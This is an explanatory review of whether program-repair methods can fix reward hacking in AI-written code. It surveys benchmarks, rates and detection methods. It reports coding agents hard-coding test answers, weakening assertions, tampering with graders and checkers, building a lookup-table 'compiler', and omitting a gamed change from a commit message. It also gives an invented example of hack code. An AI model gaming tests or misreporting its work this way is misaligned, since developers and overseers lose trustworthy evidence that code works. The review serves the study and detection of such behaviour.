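# Can program repair methods correct reward hacking in code written by AI? Retrieved context, multi-location patches and the limits of local edits

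## What are program repair and reward hacking, and why compare them?

Program repair means automatically generating source-code edits that fix a bug. A repair tool usually checks its edits by running the program's tests. Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score on a task without doing the task, and for a model that writes code, the score usually comes from tests as well. Both fields therefore rely on the assumption that code that passes its tests does what its developers wanted, and both have had problems when that assumption was false.

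This shared problem suggests that a tool that fixes bugs might also fix code that games its tests. A hack can involve several places in the code, so the most relevant repair methods look beyond a single line. *MultiMend* (Gharibi, Sadreddini and Fakhrahmad, 2025) retrieves related lines from the buggy file before it writes a fix, and it combines edits from several places into one patch. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies such a system to reward hacks, so the case for trying rests on separate evidence from the two fields and on an analogy between them.

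### The repair loop

Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Automated Program Repair*, state the problem compactly. Given a program P and a test suite T, where P fails at least one test in T, find a small change to P after which it passes all of T. The failing tests show that something is wrong, and the passing tests mark behaviour that the change should leave alone. Their teaching example, put into Python, classifies a triangle by its sides:

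```python
def triangle(a, b, c):
    if a <= 0 or b <= 0 or c <= 0: return "invalid"
    if a == b == c:                return "equilateral"
    if a == b or b != c:           return "isosceles"   # wrong
    return "scalene"
```

This function returns "scalene" for sides 3, 2, 2 and "isosceles" for sides 2, 3, 4. Both answers are wrong, so tests with those inputs fail.

A typical tool then works in three phases, according to *ComPass* (2026), a study of how to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. The first is fault localisation, in which the tool looks for the lines or files that cause the failure and ranks them by how likely they are to be responsible. Next, it generates candidate patches for the highest-ranked places. Finally, it applies the candidates one by one and runs the tests, and the simplest version stops at the first candidate that passes them all. Many evaluations skip fault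 localisation. Gharibi and colleagues, for example, gave their system the exact location of every bug, a common practice that keeps differences in localisation from affecting a comparison of how well tools write patches.

Methods for generating candidate patches have changed a great deal. GenProg, a tool from 2009, evolved patches by genetic programming and favoured variants that passed more tests. Other tools applied templates, such as a null-pointer check before a dereference. SemFix used each test to work out what the faulty condition should return (true for sides 3, 2, 2, false for 2, 3, 4), then solved for an expression that fits. Later tools learned from past fixes; Gharibi and colleagues trained a small model of 60 million parameters on about 2.3 million pairs of buggy and fixed code. Large language models came next, and *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues,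 2025, since extended to April 2026) classifies 66 systems that use them. Some rely on extra training for repair, some on a well-built prompt, and some on a fixed sequence of steps scripted by a designer. In the rest, called agents, the language model controls at least part of the process as it runs. RepairAgent was the first autonomous agent of this sort, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024). General coding agents such as SWE-agent, discussed in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), now repair whole repositories and can start from a bug report in plain English.

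Today, repair tools and coding models are often both language models that edit files and run tests, so an agent assigned to remove a hack could write another one.

### Patches, tests and oracles

A *hunk* is a block of consecutive changed lines. Replacing the faulty condition in the triangle function with `if a == b or b == c or a == c:` is a patch with one hunk. If a drawing routine in another file repeated the same faulty condition, the fix would need two hunks. A patch with two or more hunks is a *multi-hunk* patch.

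A *plausible patch* compiles and passes all available tests. A *correct patch* does what the developers intended, which researchers usually judge by comparing it with the developers' own fix. The one-hunk patch above is correct. The following line is plausible and nothing more:

`if a == b or b == c or (a == 2 and c == 2):`

It passes because only one of the six tests has an isosceles triangle whose first and third sides match, with sides 2, 3, 2. For sides 5, 7, 5 the patched function returns "scalene". Le Goues and colleagues show a cruder version, with a separate `if` that returns the expected answer for each test input. They call this overfitting, and researchers in the field have long worried about it. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found that most plausible patches from three early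 tools amounted to deleting functionality.

An *oracle* is whatever is used to decide whether a program's behaviour is correct. In the test `assert triangle(2, 3, 2) == "isosceles"`, the oracle is the expected value, `"isosceles"`. A reference solution, a compiler, a second model acting as judge or a person can also be an oracle.

*Visible tests* are tests that the coding model can run or read while it works; *held-out tests* check the same specification, but the model never has access to them. Suppose the 2, 3, 2 test is visible and `assert triangle(5, 7, 5) == "isosceles"` is held out. The merely plausible patch passes the first and fails the second. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark on this contrast. For a database task, the visible tests exercise SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them in single queries. The benchmark's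 measure of reward hacking is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests:

Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out)

The held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, so a complete implementation should pass both suites and have a gap of zero. A positive gap shows that the visible score overstates the quality of the code, but the cause may be an ordinary failure to make two features work together rather than reward hacking.

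### How coding models come to game their tests

Reward hacking is the form of specification gaming that involves a score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the wider term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a proxy reward, which the system optimises, with the true reward, which the designer cares about. The proxy is hackable if raising its expected value can lower the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

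Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. The broader sense suits a comparison with program repair. In this sense, reward hacking is specification gaming against a score, whether or not the model is still in training. Here the score is usually the result of a test suite.

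The tests are used during training through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. In the variant that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic checker and is typically just pass or fail. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline for producing such scores in bulk. The pipeline takes a merged change from GitHub and separates the fix from its tests. It then restores the repository to its state before the fix and produces a script that runs the tests. The script has to fail on the buggy repository and pass on the repaired one. After that check, the model attempts the fix, and the script's result is the reward. The script, the tests and the machinery around them form the *verifier*.

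Many of these training tasks are effectively program repair problems. Le Goues and colleagues describe how repair researchers collect bugs in much the same way, by searching project histories for bug fixes and the accompanying tests. In this kind of training, a coding model acts as a patch generator, and training updates its weights according to which patches were plausible.

Coding agents still rely on tests after training. OpenAI (2025) says it trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent, on real coding tasks to run tests repeatedly until they pass. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to supply a check such as a test suite, so that the agent can keep working until the check passes. This is sensible advice for anyone who cannot watch every step, but if nobody reads the code afterwards, the test suite is the only oversight left. Zhao and colleagues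 expect this to happen as agents write more code than developers can review.

A model under this pressure can write the triangle function with one branch per visible test. It can also interfere with how its code is checked. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, includes building an interpreter for the language Lua. Lua programs use a function called `assert` to stop with an error when a condition is false, and the interpreter under test supplies that function. An interpreter whose `assert` never fails could run every test program to completion and appear to pass. To prevent this, the benchmark also includes programs that must stop with an error.

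*The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes. An ordinary false positive comes from gaps in the tests, whereas in a hack the agent actively exploits an opening, for example by editing the tests or looking up the original fix online. The distinction is useful for deciding what to do about the model. But a repair tool has only the code to work from, and the same code can be an ordinary false positive in one case and a hack in another.

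### Where the two problems line up

The correspondence below is an inference from the definitions, and no experiment has confirmed it.

| Program repair | Reward hacking | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Bug: code that departs from the developers' intent | Hack: code or test changes that earn the score and defeat its purpose | Closely, where the hack leaves wrong behaviour in the program |
| Fault location: the lines or files that cause a failure | Hack site: a place in the code or tests that takes part in the hack | Partly; a repair tool normally edits the program and trusts the tests |
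| Failing test: evidence of the bug and a guide to its location | Missing signal: all visible tests pass | Poorly |
| Patch: an edit that makes the failing tests pass | Correction: an edit that restores the intended behaviour | Partly; a correction may turn passing tests into failing ones |

The third row shows the main difficulty. People normally discover a bug because a test fails, but a successful hack makes the tests pass. The repair problem is formally defined for a program that fails at least one test in T, which excludes a hacked program that passes all of T. If someone ran the repair loop on that program anyway, the best patch would be no change.

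The loop can also reject a correct fix. Some of the coding problems used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have one unit test that expects a wrong answer. Code that solves the stated problem fails that test, so a model can pass the whole suite only by producing the wrong answer for that input. If the model does this by adding a special case, a repair tool would be right to remove it, but the edit would break a test that passed before. The usual validation rule requires a patch to preserve every passing test, so the tool would discard the correction.

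Two qualifications soften this contradiction between the fields. First, ordinary bugs do not always come with a failing test either. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) points out that such tests are often missing when somebody reports a bug, so the repair agent has to write one. But the person reporting the bug has at least noticed a symptom and described it, and *From Finding to Fixing* treats localisation from such descriptions as an established alternative to localisation from tests. With a hack, there may be no report to start from. Second, a hack lacks a failing test only relative to a particular set of tests. If a held-out test checks sides 5, 7, 5, the gamed triangle function fails it and can be treated as an ordinary bug. Repair then depends largely on where that extra test comes from and whether its oracle is right.

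### What there is to correct

"Correcting a reward hack" can mean changing the submitted code, the tests or specification, or the model that wrote the code. For the triangle function, these would mean replacing the special cases with the proper condition, adding the 5, 7, 5 test, or retraining the model to stop writing special cases. Program repair in its usual form changes only the submitted code.

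Sometimes the problem lies outside the code. If a unit test expects a wrong answer, someone has to correct the test before any repair tool can recognise a good patch. If an agent finds the original fix online and submits it, the code may be correct and need no repair, but the reward has still made the agent more likely to look up answers.

Changes to code or tests also leave the model's tendencies unchanged, so correcting one submission doesn't prevent reward hacking in the next. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The Qwen Team go further and write that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched", because sustained optimisation of an imperfect measure will keep producing it. Their claim is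 about the training process, and it can be true even if a particular hacked program can be repaired. A developer with such a program in a repository still needs working code, whatever happens to the model later.

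## What does reward hacking in code look like, and how often does it span several places?

Whether a repair tool can fix a hacked program depends on what the hack changed and where. If the hack is a special case in one function, the tool has only a small piece of code to fix. If the hack altered a test, the change is in a file that repair tools normally leave alone. Some programs pass every visible test but fail in use, with no single line that a tool could identify as the cause.

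### What a hack falsifies

Two detailed lists of hacking behaviours appeared in 2026, both from teams that train agents to fix bugs in real repositories. *The Verification Horizon* defines seven behaviours. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding agent from Microsoft Research, uses 17 codes. Any one of eleven codes can mark a run as a hack on its own. The other six flag runs for review or record lesser problems, such as a claim that the tests passed when no test run had succeeded.

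The simplest hack hard-codes the expected answers, as in a triangle function with one branch per visible test. Such code may branch on a sample value, the name of a test file or an expected string. Kim and colleagues also include a subtler version, the narrow special case, in which a patch makes the reported example bypass the faulty code but leaves the fault in place. In their example, a patch switches to a different method for symbolic matrices with five or more rows, the size at which the reported example began to fail. A catch-all exception handler that silences the reported error works in a similar way. An odd-looking condition isn't always a hack, since some bugs occur on only one platform or at one boundary. To distinguish a hack from a bad fix, Kim and colleagues ask whether the patch repairs the behaviour in general or only avoids the failure in the reported example.

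Other hacks leave the program wrong and change the tests or their fixtures, the prepared data that tests run on. An agent can weaken an assertion, replace a stored output with whatever its own code produces, or mark a failing test to be skipped. The benchmark EvilGenie deliberately allows such edits. Whether they work depends on the grader. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, the grader overwrites the test files it relies on, so weakening those files has no effect. Changes to any other test file remain and can hide a regression.

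Editing a test can also be legitimate, because a correct fix may change what the program should output. A useless test can be accidental. One agent wrote a test for its own patch that required every threshold to be at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of every number. The intended condition used "and" instead of "or", and Kim and colleagues allow that such a slip may be honest.

Agents also interfere with the scoring system. They may alter which tests run, change a time limit or replace a program that the scorer calls. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detection system for agent benchmarks, describes a task in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The agent's submission switched off part of the checker, so an invalid proof earned the full reward. The scorer ran in an isolated environment, but it rebuilt the project from the submitted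 files, which included the setting that disabled the check.

Three of the seven behaviours in *The Verification Horizon* involve finding the original fix, online or in the repository's history, and misrepresent only where the code came from. Another, evaluator-aware patching, concerns an agent's reasons for keeping a change and may leave no trace in the code. The table sorts the remaining behaviours and a form that appears on neither list. The last column is inferred from the definitions.

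| What is false | *The Verification Horizon* | Kim and colleagues | Where the changes probably sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's answers | Visible-test overfitting | Narrow special case; broad exception handler | One or a few places in the program |
| The tests or fixtures | Test-oracle tampering | Weakened test; inserted skip marker | Test files and stored outputs |
| The scoring machinery | Evaluation-harness tampering | Harness or environment tampering | Configuration and support files |
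| The appearance of a complete system | No category | No category | Across the program |

The last row comes from SpecBench and is probably missing from the two lists because both come from studies of changes to repositories that already had an architecture, whereas agents in SpecBench build whole systems from little more than stubs.

### How the gap grows with the program

Zhao and colleagues assembled 30 tasks for SpecBench. Their reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and the visible tests. A task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests on average, and the reference solution passes all of them.

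The study covers about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. OpenCode is open source and ran several models. An outer search program repeatedly prompted the agent for a revision and selected which version to develop next. Visible scores were close to perfect for nearly every combination of agent and search method, but held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods.

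The worst gaps grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues measured size by the number of lines L in the reference solution and looked at the 90th percentile of the gap, the value that only one run in ten exceeds. Their fitted line rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size:

Δ₉₀(10L) ≈ Δ₉₀(L) + 27 points

The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues suggest that connections between features multiply much faster than tests of single features, so a large program has more places where parts that work separately can fail together. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so a program's length is a poor guide to its gap.

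More search did not reliably close the gap, which stayed above zero throughout and rose in the later steps for Codex and Claude Code. An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix, found a similar gap when agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible measure was the kernel's speed on its own, and the real one was the speed of a full training job that used it. The gap between the two success rates widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

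Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by showing the agent tests that combine several features, leaving the held-out suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They conclude that such tests help an agent that can combine the features but lacks the signal to do so, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

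### A lookup table, a database and a compiler

The most blatant hack in SpecBench came from Codex on the C compiler task. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each input and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

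This hack is concentrated in the table and the code that reads it. Both serve only the hack, so a reviewer who finds them can delete them without untangling them from other code. But deleting them leaves no compiler, and the visible tests fail again. Those failures at least give a repair tool accurate evidence to work from, but somebody still has to write the compiler. In this run, the best correction was probably to return to the version that the search had passed over.

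The SQL database fails differently. It passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its code handles SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING in separate routines, and each routine passes the tests for its own feature. But the routines share no record of which columns the join has produced, which names the query has changed or which totals it has computed. If a query joins a table of employees to a table of departments, groups the result by a column from the join and keeps only some of the groups, the grouping routine cannot find the column.

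None of those routines contains a mistake like the wrong condition in the triangle function. Each does what its own tests require, and the fault is a shared structure that the agent never wrote. A correction has to create that structure and then change every routine to use it, and the edits depend on one another. Fault localisation has little to offer here, since the missing structure has no lines to rank. (The 35% is a rough figure. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about nine points.)

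Claude's C Compiler falls between these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines of Rust under human supervision. The project's target was a suite of more than 900 C programs from GCC, all of which the compiler passes. When Zhao and colleagues, who had no part in building it, ran it on SpecBench, it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points is much smaller than the median gap of 55 points for agents working on the same task under one of the search methods.

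Almost all the failures involve invalid programs that the compiler should reject. For example, it accepts a `break` statement outside any loop and a call that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The GCC suite checks that valid programs run correctly, but not that invalid ones produce an error. The faults are in several places, but the missing checks look largely independent, so a developer could probably add them one at a time.

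The 14.5-point gap may also understate the problem. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the GCC suite that the compiler's builders had already used as their target. If the compiler passes all 150, its pass rate on the remaining tests is about 66%, and the gap grows to about 31 points.

### Deliberate exploit or missing skill

Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for every positive gap, but they write that the agent's work on the SQL database was not deliberate hacking. When they inspected the generated programs manually, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more programs had features that didn't work together or failed on edge cases.

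Part of the gap may come from lack of skill. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had larger gaps, although their visible scores were about as high as other models'. Weaker models also produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs made of isolated features. A novice programmer working through the same list of tests might well produce the same database.

A lack of skill can't fully explain the SQL gap, because the gap fell sharply once the visible tests combined features. The agents could evidently do much of that work but hadn't done it when their score didn't depend on it. This shows the effect of an incentive, but it doesn't establish intent. A SpecBench gap therefore mixes inability, neglect and occasional cheating in unknown proportions. More skill can also make hacking more likely. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that some models, before reinforcement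 learning, struggled to get far enough in complicated tasks to have an opportunity to hack.

Other researchers have tried to identify deliberate exploits more strictly. ImpossibleBench uses tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so no honest solution can pass. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect a real solution. They call it a violation only if the record of the run also shows a concrete way around the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. This distinction is hard to apply even with the full record. When two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations, they agreed on 31, and the same person was stricter in every disagreement.

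*why do models task game*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, gives some direct evidence about motive. In its experiments, DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming changed with the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success, which would not happen if the gaming were a fixed habit. In one run, the model had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing their appearance. It reached 143 milliseconds by shortening the window of data that determined the colours, after which only 7.7% of the output matched the original. The model had noted several times in its reasoning that the automated checks did not cover appearance, and it left the change out of its commit message. Cheating of this kind occurred in only 2 of 77 runs, but in the code it looks like an ordinary parameter change.

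The difficulty of a repair depends more on the structure of the fault than on the model's motive. The lookup table is easy to remove and the disconnected database is hard to fix, whether the model produced them on purpose or by mistake.

### How often models game their tests

Published rates run from zero to above 70%, largely because the studies count different things.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested frontier models from 2025 in eight settings, three of which they class as coding. Every model gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, had the lowest. After reinforcement learning, the rate of gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings, compared with 43% in the others. All six models that allowed the comparison gamed more at higher reasoning effort, although the error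 bars overlapped for three of them. Explicitly telling models not to use the exploit brought the rate close to zero in a sales task but had less effect on programming problems.

Those coding figures come from only three settings. In one, the model summarises articles from a command line, and gaming means inventing a summary for an empty file, which leaves no program to repair. The other two are the programming problems with one wrong test, where a single special case is enough to pass. The study did not include long coding projects, so its rates can't show how often hacks span several places in the code.

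Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs from newer models. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks, they compared models from the same company on tasks the models had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt contained a confirmed violation. The share of tasks counted rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, were much lower, at 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 5% for the Claude models. Luo and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the runs differed in their access to the network and to repository history.

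Even the 73% does not measure how much code needs repair, because many violations consisted of finding the reference solution in the repository's history, and the resulting code can be correct.

*The Verification Horizon* gives separate figures for hacks that change code. An automated review of one Qwen model's training runs found overfitting to visible tests in 30.0%, tampering with the scoring machinery in 8.3% and tampering with tests in 3.7%. About 60% of all runs passed, compared with 52% of those that overfitted to the tests, 41% of those that tampered with the machinery and 47% of those that tampered with the tests. The Qwen Team had already closed several known loopholes, which would make tampering less likely to succeed. The model may also have turned to shortcuts more often on problems it was failing anyway.

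Kim and colleagues used stricter criteria and found far fewer hacks, with confirmed attempts in about 2% to 3% of runs. The most common attempt was to weaken a test, which the grader then restored. In one analysis, automatic rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and language-model judges confirmed only 31. Kim and colleagues report that no attempt succeeded, but an appendix to the same paper describes one as a confirmed effective hack.

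### How many places a hack occupies

None of these studies counts how many places in the code a hack occupies. They count runs, categories or routes to the reward, so they provide only indirect evidence of how often a hack spans several places.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 hacking runs from command-line tasks and sorted them into 11 overlapping categories. The most common category, with 2,243 runs, is the hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. The category counts add up to 6,447 labels, or about 1.8 per run, but two labels can apply to the same piece of code. For example, a ten-line script that prints a stored answer could count both as hollow and as faking its output. The runs are also unusual because the prompt told the agents to look for ways around the tests. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also records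 every category that a run triggers and marks one as primary, but it doesn't record where in the code each one occurred.

Zheng and colleagues come closer by counting episodes, meaning independent routes to the reward. They found 419 episodes in 314 hacking runs, and 80 of the runs, about a quarter, had more than one. In 110 episodes, the hack started from one weakness and gained the reward through another. For instance, an agent might alter a file that the scorer relies on so that the scorer treats a failed check as a pass. This suggests that composite hacks are not unusual. But counting routes doesn't show how many files a hack spans, since one route can involve several files and two routes can meet in the same file. The quarter isn't a general rate either, because the researchers assembled a small collection for close study from more than 31,000 public runs and included hacks that somebody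 had prompted.

In the same collection, the typical first attempt at a hack came about 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done legitimate work. A repair tool would therefore often have to handle a mixture of genuine and gamed code, and deleting everything suspicious could destroy useful work.

How common multi-place hacks are also depends on what counts as a hack. If only deliberate exploits count, many of the documented examples are fairly compact, such as a special case, a weakened assertion, a changed setting or a lookup table. If SpecBench's isolated features count as well, faults that spread across a program are common and make up the larger share of what Zhao and colleagues found. Both statements are inferences from descriptions of the hacks, not from a count of the places each hack spans.

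*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a procedure that researchers could adapt to make such a count. Its agents handle simulated orders and can inflate their score by dropping required orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. The procedure reverses each trick separately and recalculates the score. If reversing either one alone lowers the score, the run counts as a "mixed exploit". A version for code would revert each suspect edit separately, rerun the visible tests and count the edits whose removal lowers the score. Such a count would miss duplicates, because if either of two special cases is enough to pass a test, removing just one changes nothing. It would also find no hack sites in the SQL database, where the problem comes from code that the agent didn't write.

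## How can a hack be located when no test fails?

Spectrum-based fault localisation, a standard method, compares the code that runs in failing tests with the code that runs in passing tests. *A Critical Evaluation of Spectrum-Based Fault Localization Techniques*, by Keller, Grunske and colleagues, describes the method's starting point as a set of failing and successful test executions. A successful hack passes every test, so there are no failing executions to compare.

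Many repair evaluations, like that of Gharibi and colleagues, supply the location of each bug, so they offer little guidance on locating a hack, which may be harder than repairing it.

### The Ochiai formula

The method first records which parts of the program each test runs. A part can be a single statement, a block or a whole function. It then scores each part by how closely its use coincides with the failures. A common choice of score is the Ochiai coefficient:

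score = ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep))

- ef is the number of failing tests that run the part.
- nf is the number of failing tests that do not run it.
- ep is the number of passing tests that run it.

A part scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does. It scores 0 if there are failing tests but none runs it. A developer or repair tool starts with the highest-scoring part.

Biologists used the Ochiai coefficient to measure genetic similarity before it was applied to software. *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, 2006) compared it with the formulas used by three debugging tools, on 118 faulty versions of seven small programs. With the Ochiai ranking, a developer had to inspect about 5% less of the code on average than with the next-best formula. The share of code to inspect still ranged from 1% to 40%, depending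 on the program.

Abreu and colleagues also state the method's main condition: "Error detection is a prerequisite for diagnosis." In their experiment, they compared each run's output with that of a correct version of the program and counted any difference as a failure. They still had to discard 14 faulty versions: two because no test failed, eight because the fault covered more than one site, and four because the fault changed the data without changing which code ran. A hack that spans several places and passes every test would have been excluded for both of the first two reasons.

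A pass is also weak evidence that the code is sound. In the same experiment, only 1.2% to 21.1% of the runs that went through the faulty block gave a wrong output on average, depending on the program. One of the paper's examples is a function that sorts fractions but swaps only their numerators, so it still sorts correctly whenever the denominators are all equal.

### A hack with five parts

Here is an invented example. An agent has to write two functions for an online shop, and it games the tests for both:

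```python
def shipping_cost(parcel):
    if parcel in TABLE:              # C: is this a known test input?
        return TABLE[parcel]         # T: return the stored answer
    return 5.00                      # F: placeholder for everything else

def add_tax(price):
    return int(price * 1.2)          # G: drops the pence

def assert_close(got, expected):     # H: helper in the test files
    assert abs(got - expected) <= 1  # the original limit was 0.01
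```

Ten visible tests pass. Eight test the shipping cost of parcels in the table, so they run the membership check C and the lookup T. The other two run G and use H to compare its result with the right answer. For a price of £10.99, G returns 13 instead of 13.19, and the loosened helper H accepts it.

With these ten tests alone, ef and nf are both 0 for every part, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Switching formulas doesn't help. Among the alternatives that Abreu and colleagues tried, the formula from the debugging tool Tarantula is also undefined here, and the Jaccard coefficient is 0 for every part that ran.

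Now suppose somebody adds four held-out tests, each with a parcel that isn't in the table. All four pass through C to the fallback F. One of these parcels really does cost £5.00 to send, so one test passes and three fail. The scores are then:

| Part | ef | nf | ep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, fallback | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| C, membership check | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0.50 |
| T, lookup table | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
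| G, tax function | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| H, test helper | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

F ranks first, which helps because the missing calculation belongs there. But F is the unfinished code, and most of the hack scores 0. T scores 0 because it returns the right answer in every test that runs it. C gets a middling score only because execution passes through it to reach F. A repair tool that followed this ranking could write a proper calculation in F, pass all 14 tests and stop. Customers would still get the wrong tax, and the developers' test helper could not detect the error.

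Adding more tests of the shipping function would do little to change this. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund point out in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization* that the method's accuracy is inherently limited because it uses no model of the system. It relies on which code ran and which tests failed, and neither shows that T exists to satisfy the tests.

### Substitutes for a failing test

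Researchers have developed other ways to detect reward hacking. Most of these methods only classify a submission as a hack or not, whereas a repair tool needs a file or a line. The table compares how well each method locates a hack. The last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Substitute | What it returns | What it would probably find in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | A verdict; a ranked list of lines when combined with the Ochiai formula | F, then C |
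| Detection of edited test files | A file; the changed lines if the original is available | H |
| Language-model judge | A verdict, often with a code excerpt | C and T |
| Perturbing special-cased inputs | A line, once somebody suspects a particular branch | C and F |
| Readings of the model's activations | A score for the whole submission | No particular part |

### Held-out tests and edited test files

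In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared held-out tests, edit detection and language-model judges on the same submissions. For each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, they gave each agent a folder with the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The agent could edit every file. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Nine problems were "ambiguous", meaning that a test contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers.

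The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hacks were rare on the 145 unambiguous problems, where Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1% of its submissions, Codex in 0.7% and Gemini CLI in none. On the nine ambiguous problems, the rates were between 22% and 44%. On the unambiguous problems, 20.7% of Claude Code's submissions were "heuristic" solutions, such as code that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these solutions misaligned but do not call them reward hacking.

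The held-out test rule flagged any submission that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers found that, of the 14 flagged submissions, seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each honest attempt failed only one held-out test, so the number of failures may help to separate a bug from a hack.

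The rule also missed seven of the 14 hacks that the paper's tables imply. Three of the seven failed a visible test too. Claude Code, for example, sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still didn't pass. The other four passed every test, including the held-out ones. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code also got through, because the held-out tests for that problem had the same gaps as the visible ones. This is likely when held-out tests are drawn at random from the same pool, since a kind of input that nobody thought to test will be missing from both sets.

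Edit detection flagged six Gemini CLI runs, but all six programs were correct, so there was nothing to repair. Gemini CLI had deleted the test script in five of the runs and modified it in the other. The deletions came after the tests had passed, and Gabor and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to clean up its own test files. They count the modification as a hack, partly because it removed the time limit.

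In the shop example, edit detection would be more useful. It identifies H, and if the repository's history contains the original helper, a developer can restore it. The two tax tests then fail, so G is run by two of five failing tests and by no passing ones. Its Ochiai score rises from 0 to 2/√(5 × 2), or 0.63, just behind F at 0.67. (H ties with G because the same tests run both, but H now matches its original.) Undoing one part of the hack has therefore exposed another, though T still scores 0.

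### Judges that read the code

A language-model judge can look for a hack without a failing test. Gabor and colleagues gave each judge the problem statement and the final solution and asked for a verdict, a confidence level and the code that supported the verdict. Across 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 had one false alarm and no known misses on the unambiguous problems, and two false alarms and two misses on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, and only the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little to a good judge.

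This result rests on about a dozen hacks. It may also make the judges look more accurate than they are, because a person reviewed a submission in full only if a judge or another detector had flagged it, or if GPT-5 had classified it as heuristic and it passed every test. The researchers spot-checked the rest and assumed that those they didn't check were honest.

Both of GPT-5's misses involved a coding problem whose test was wrong. The code returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test, which looked like an honest mistake to a judge that couldn't see the tests. A judge in the same position would easily recognise the lookup table in the shop example but would have trouble with the other half. The tax function looks like a simple bug, and the loosened helper is in a file that the judge never receives. Giving the judge the test files and their history should help with both.

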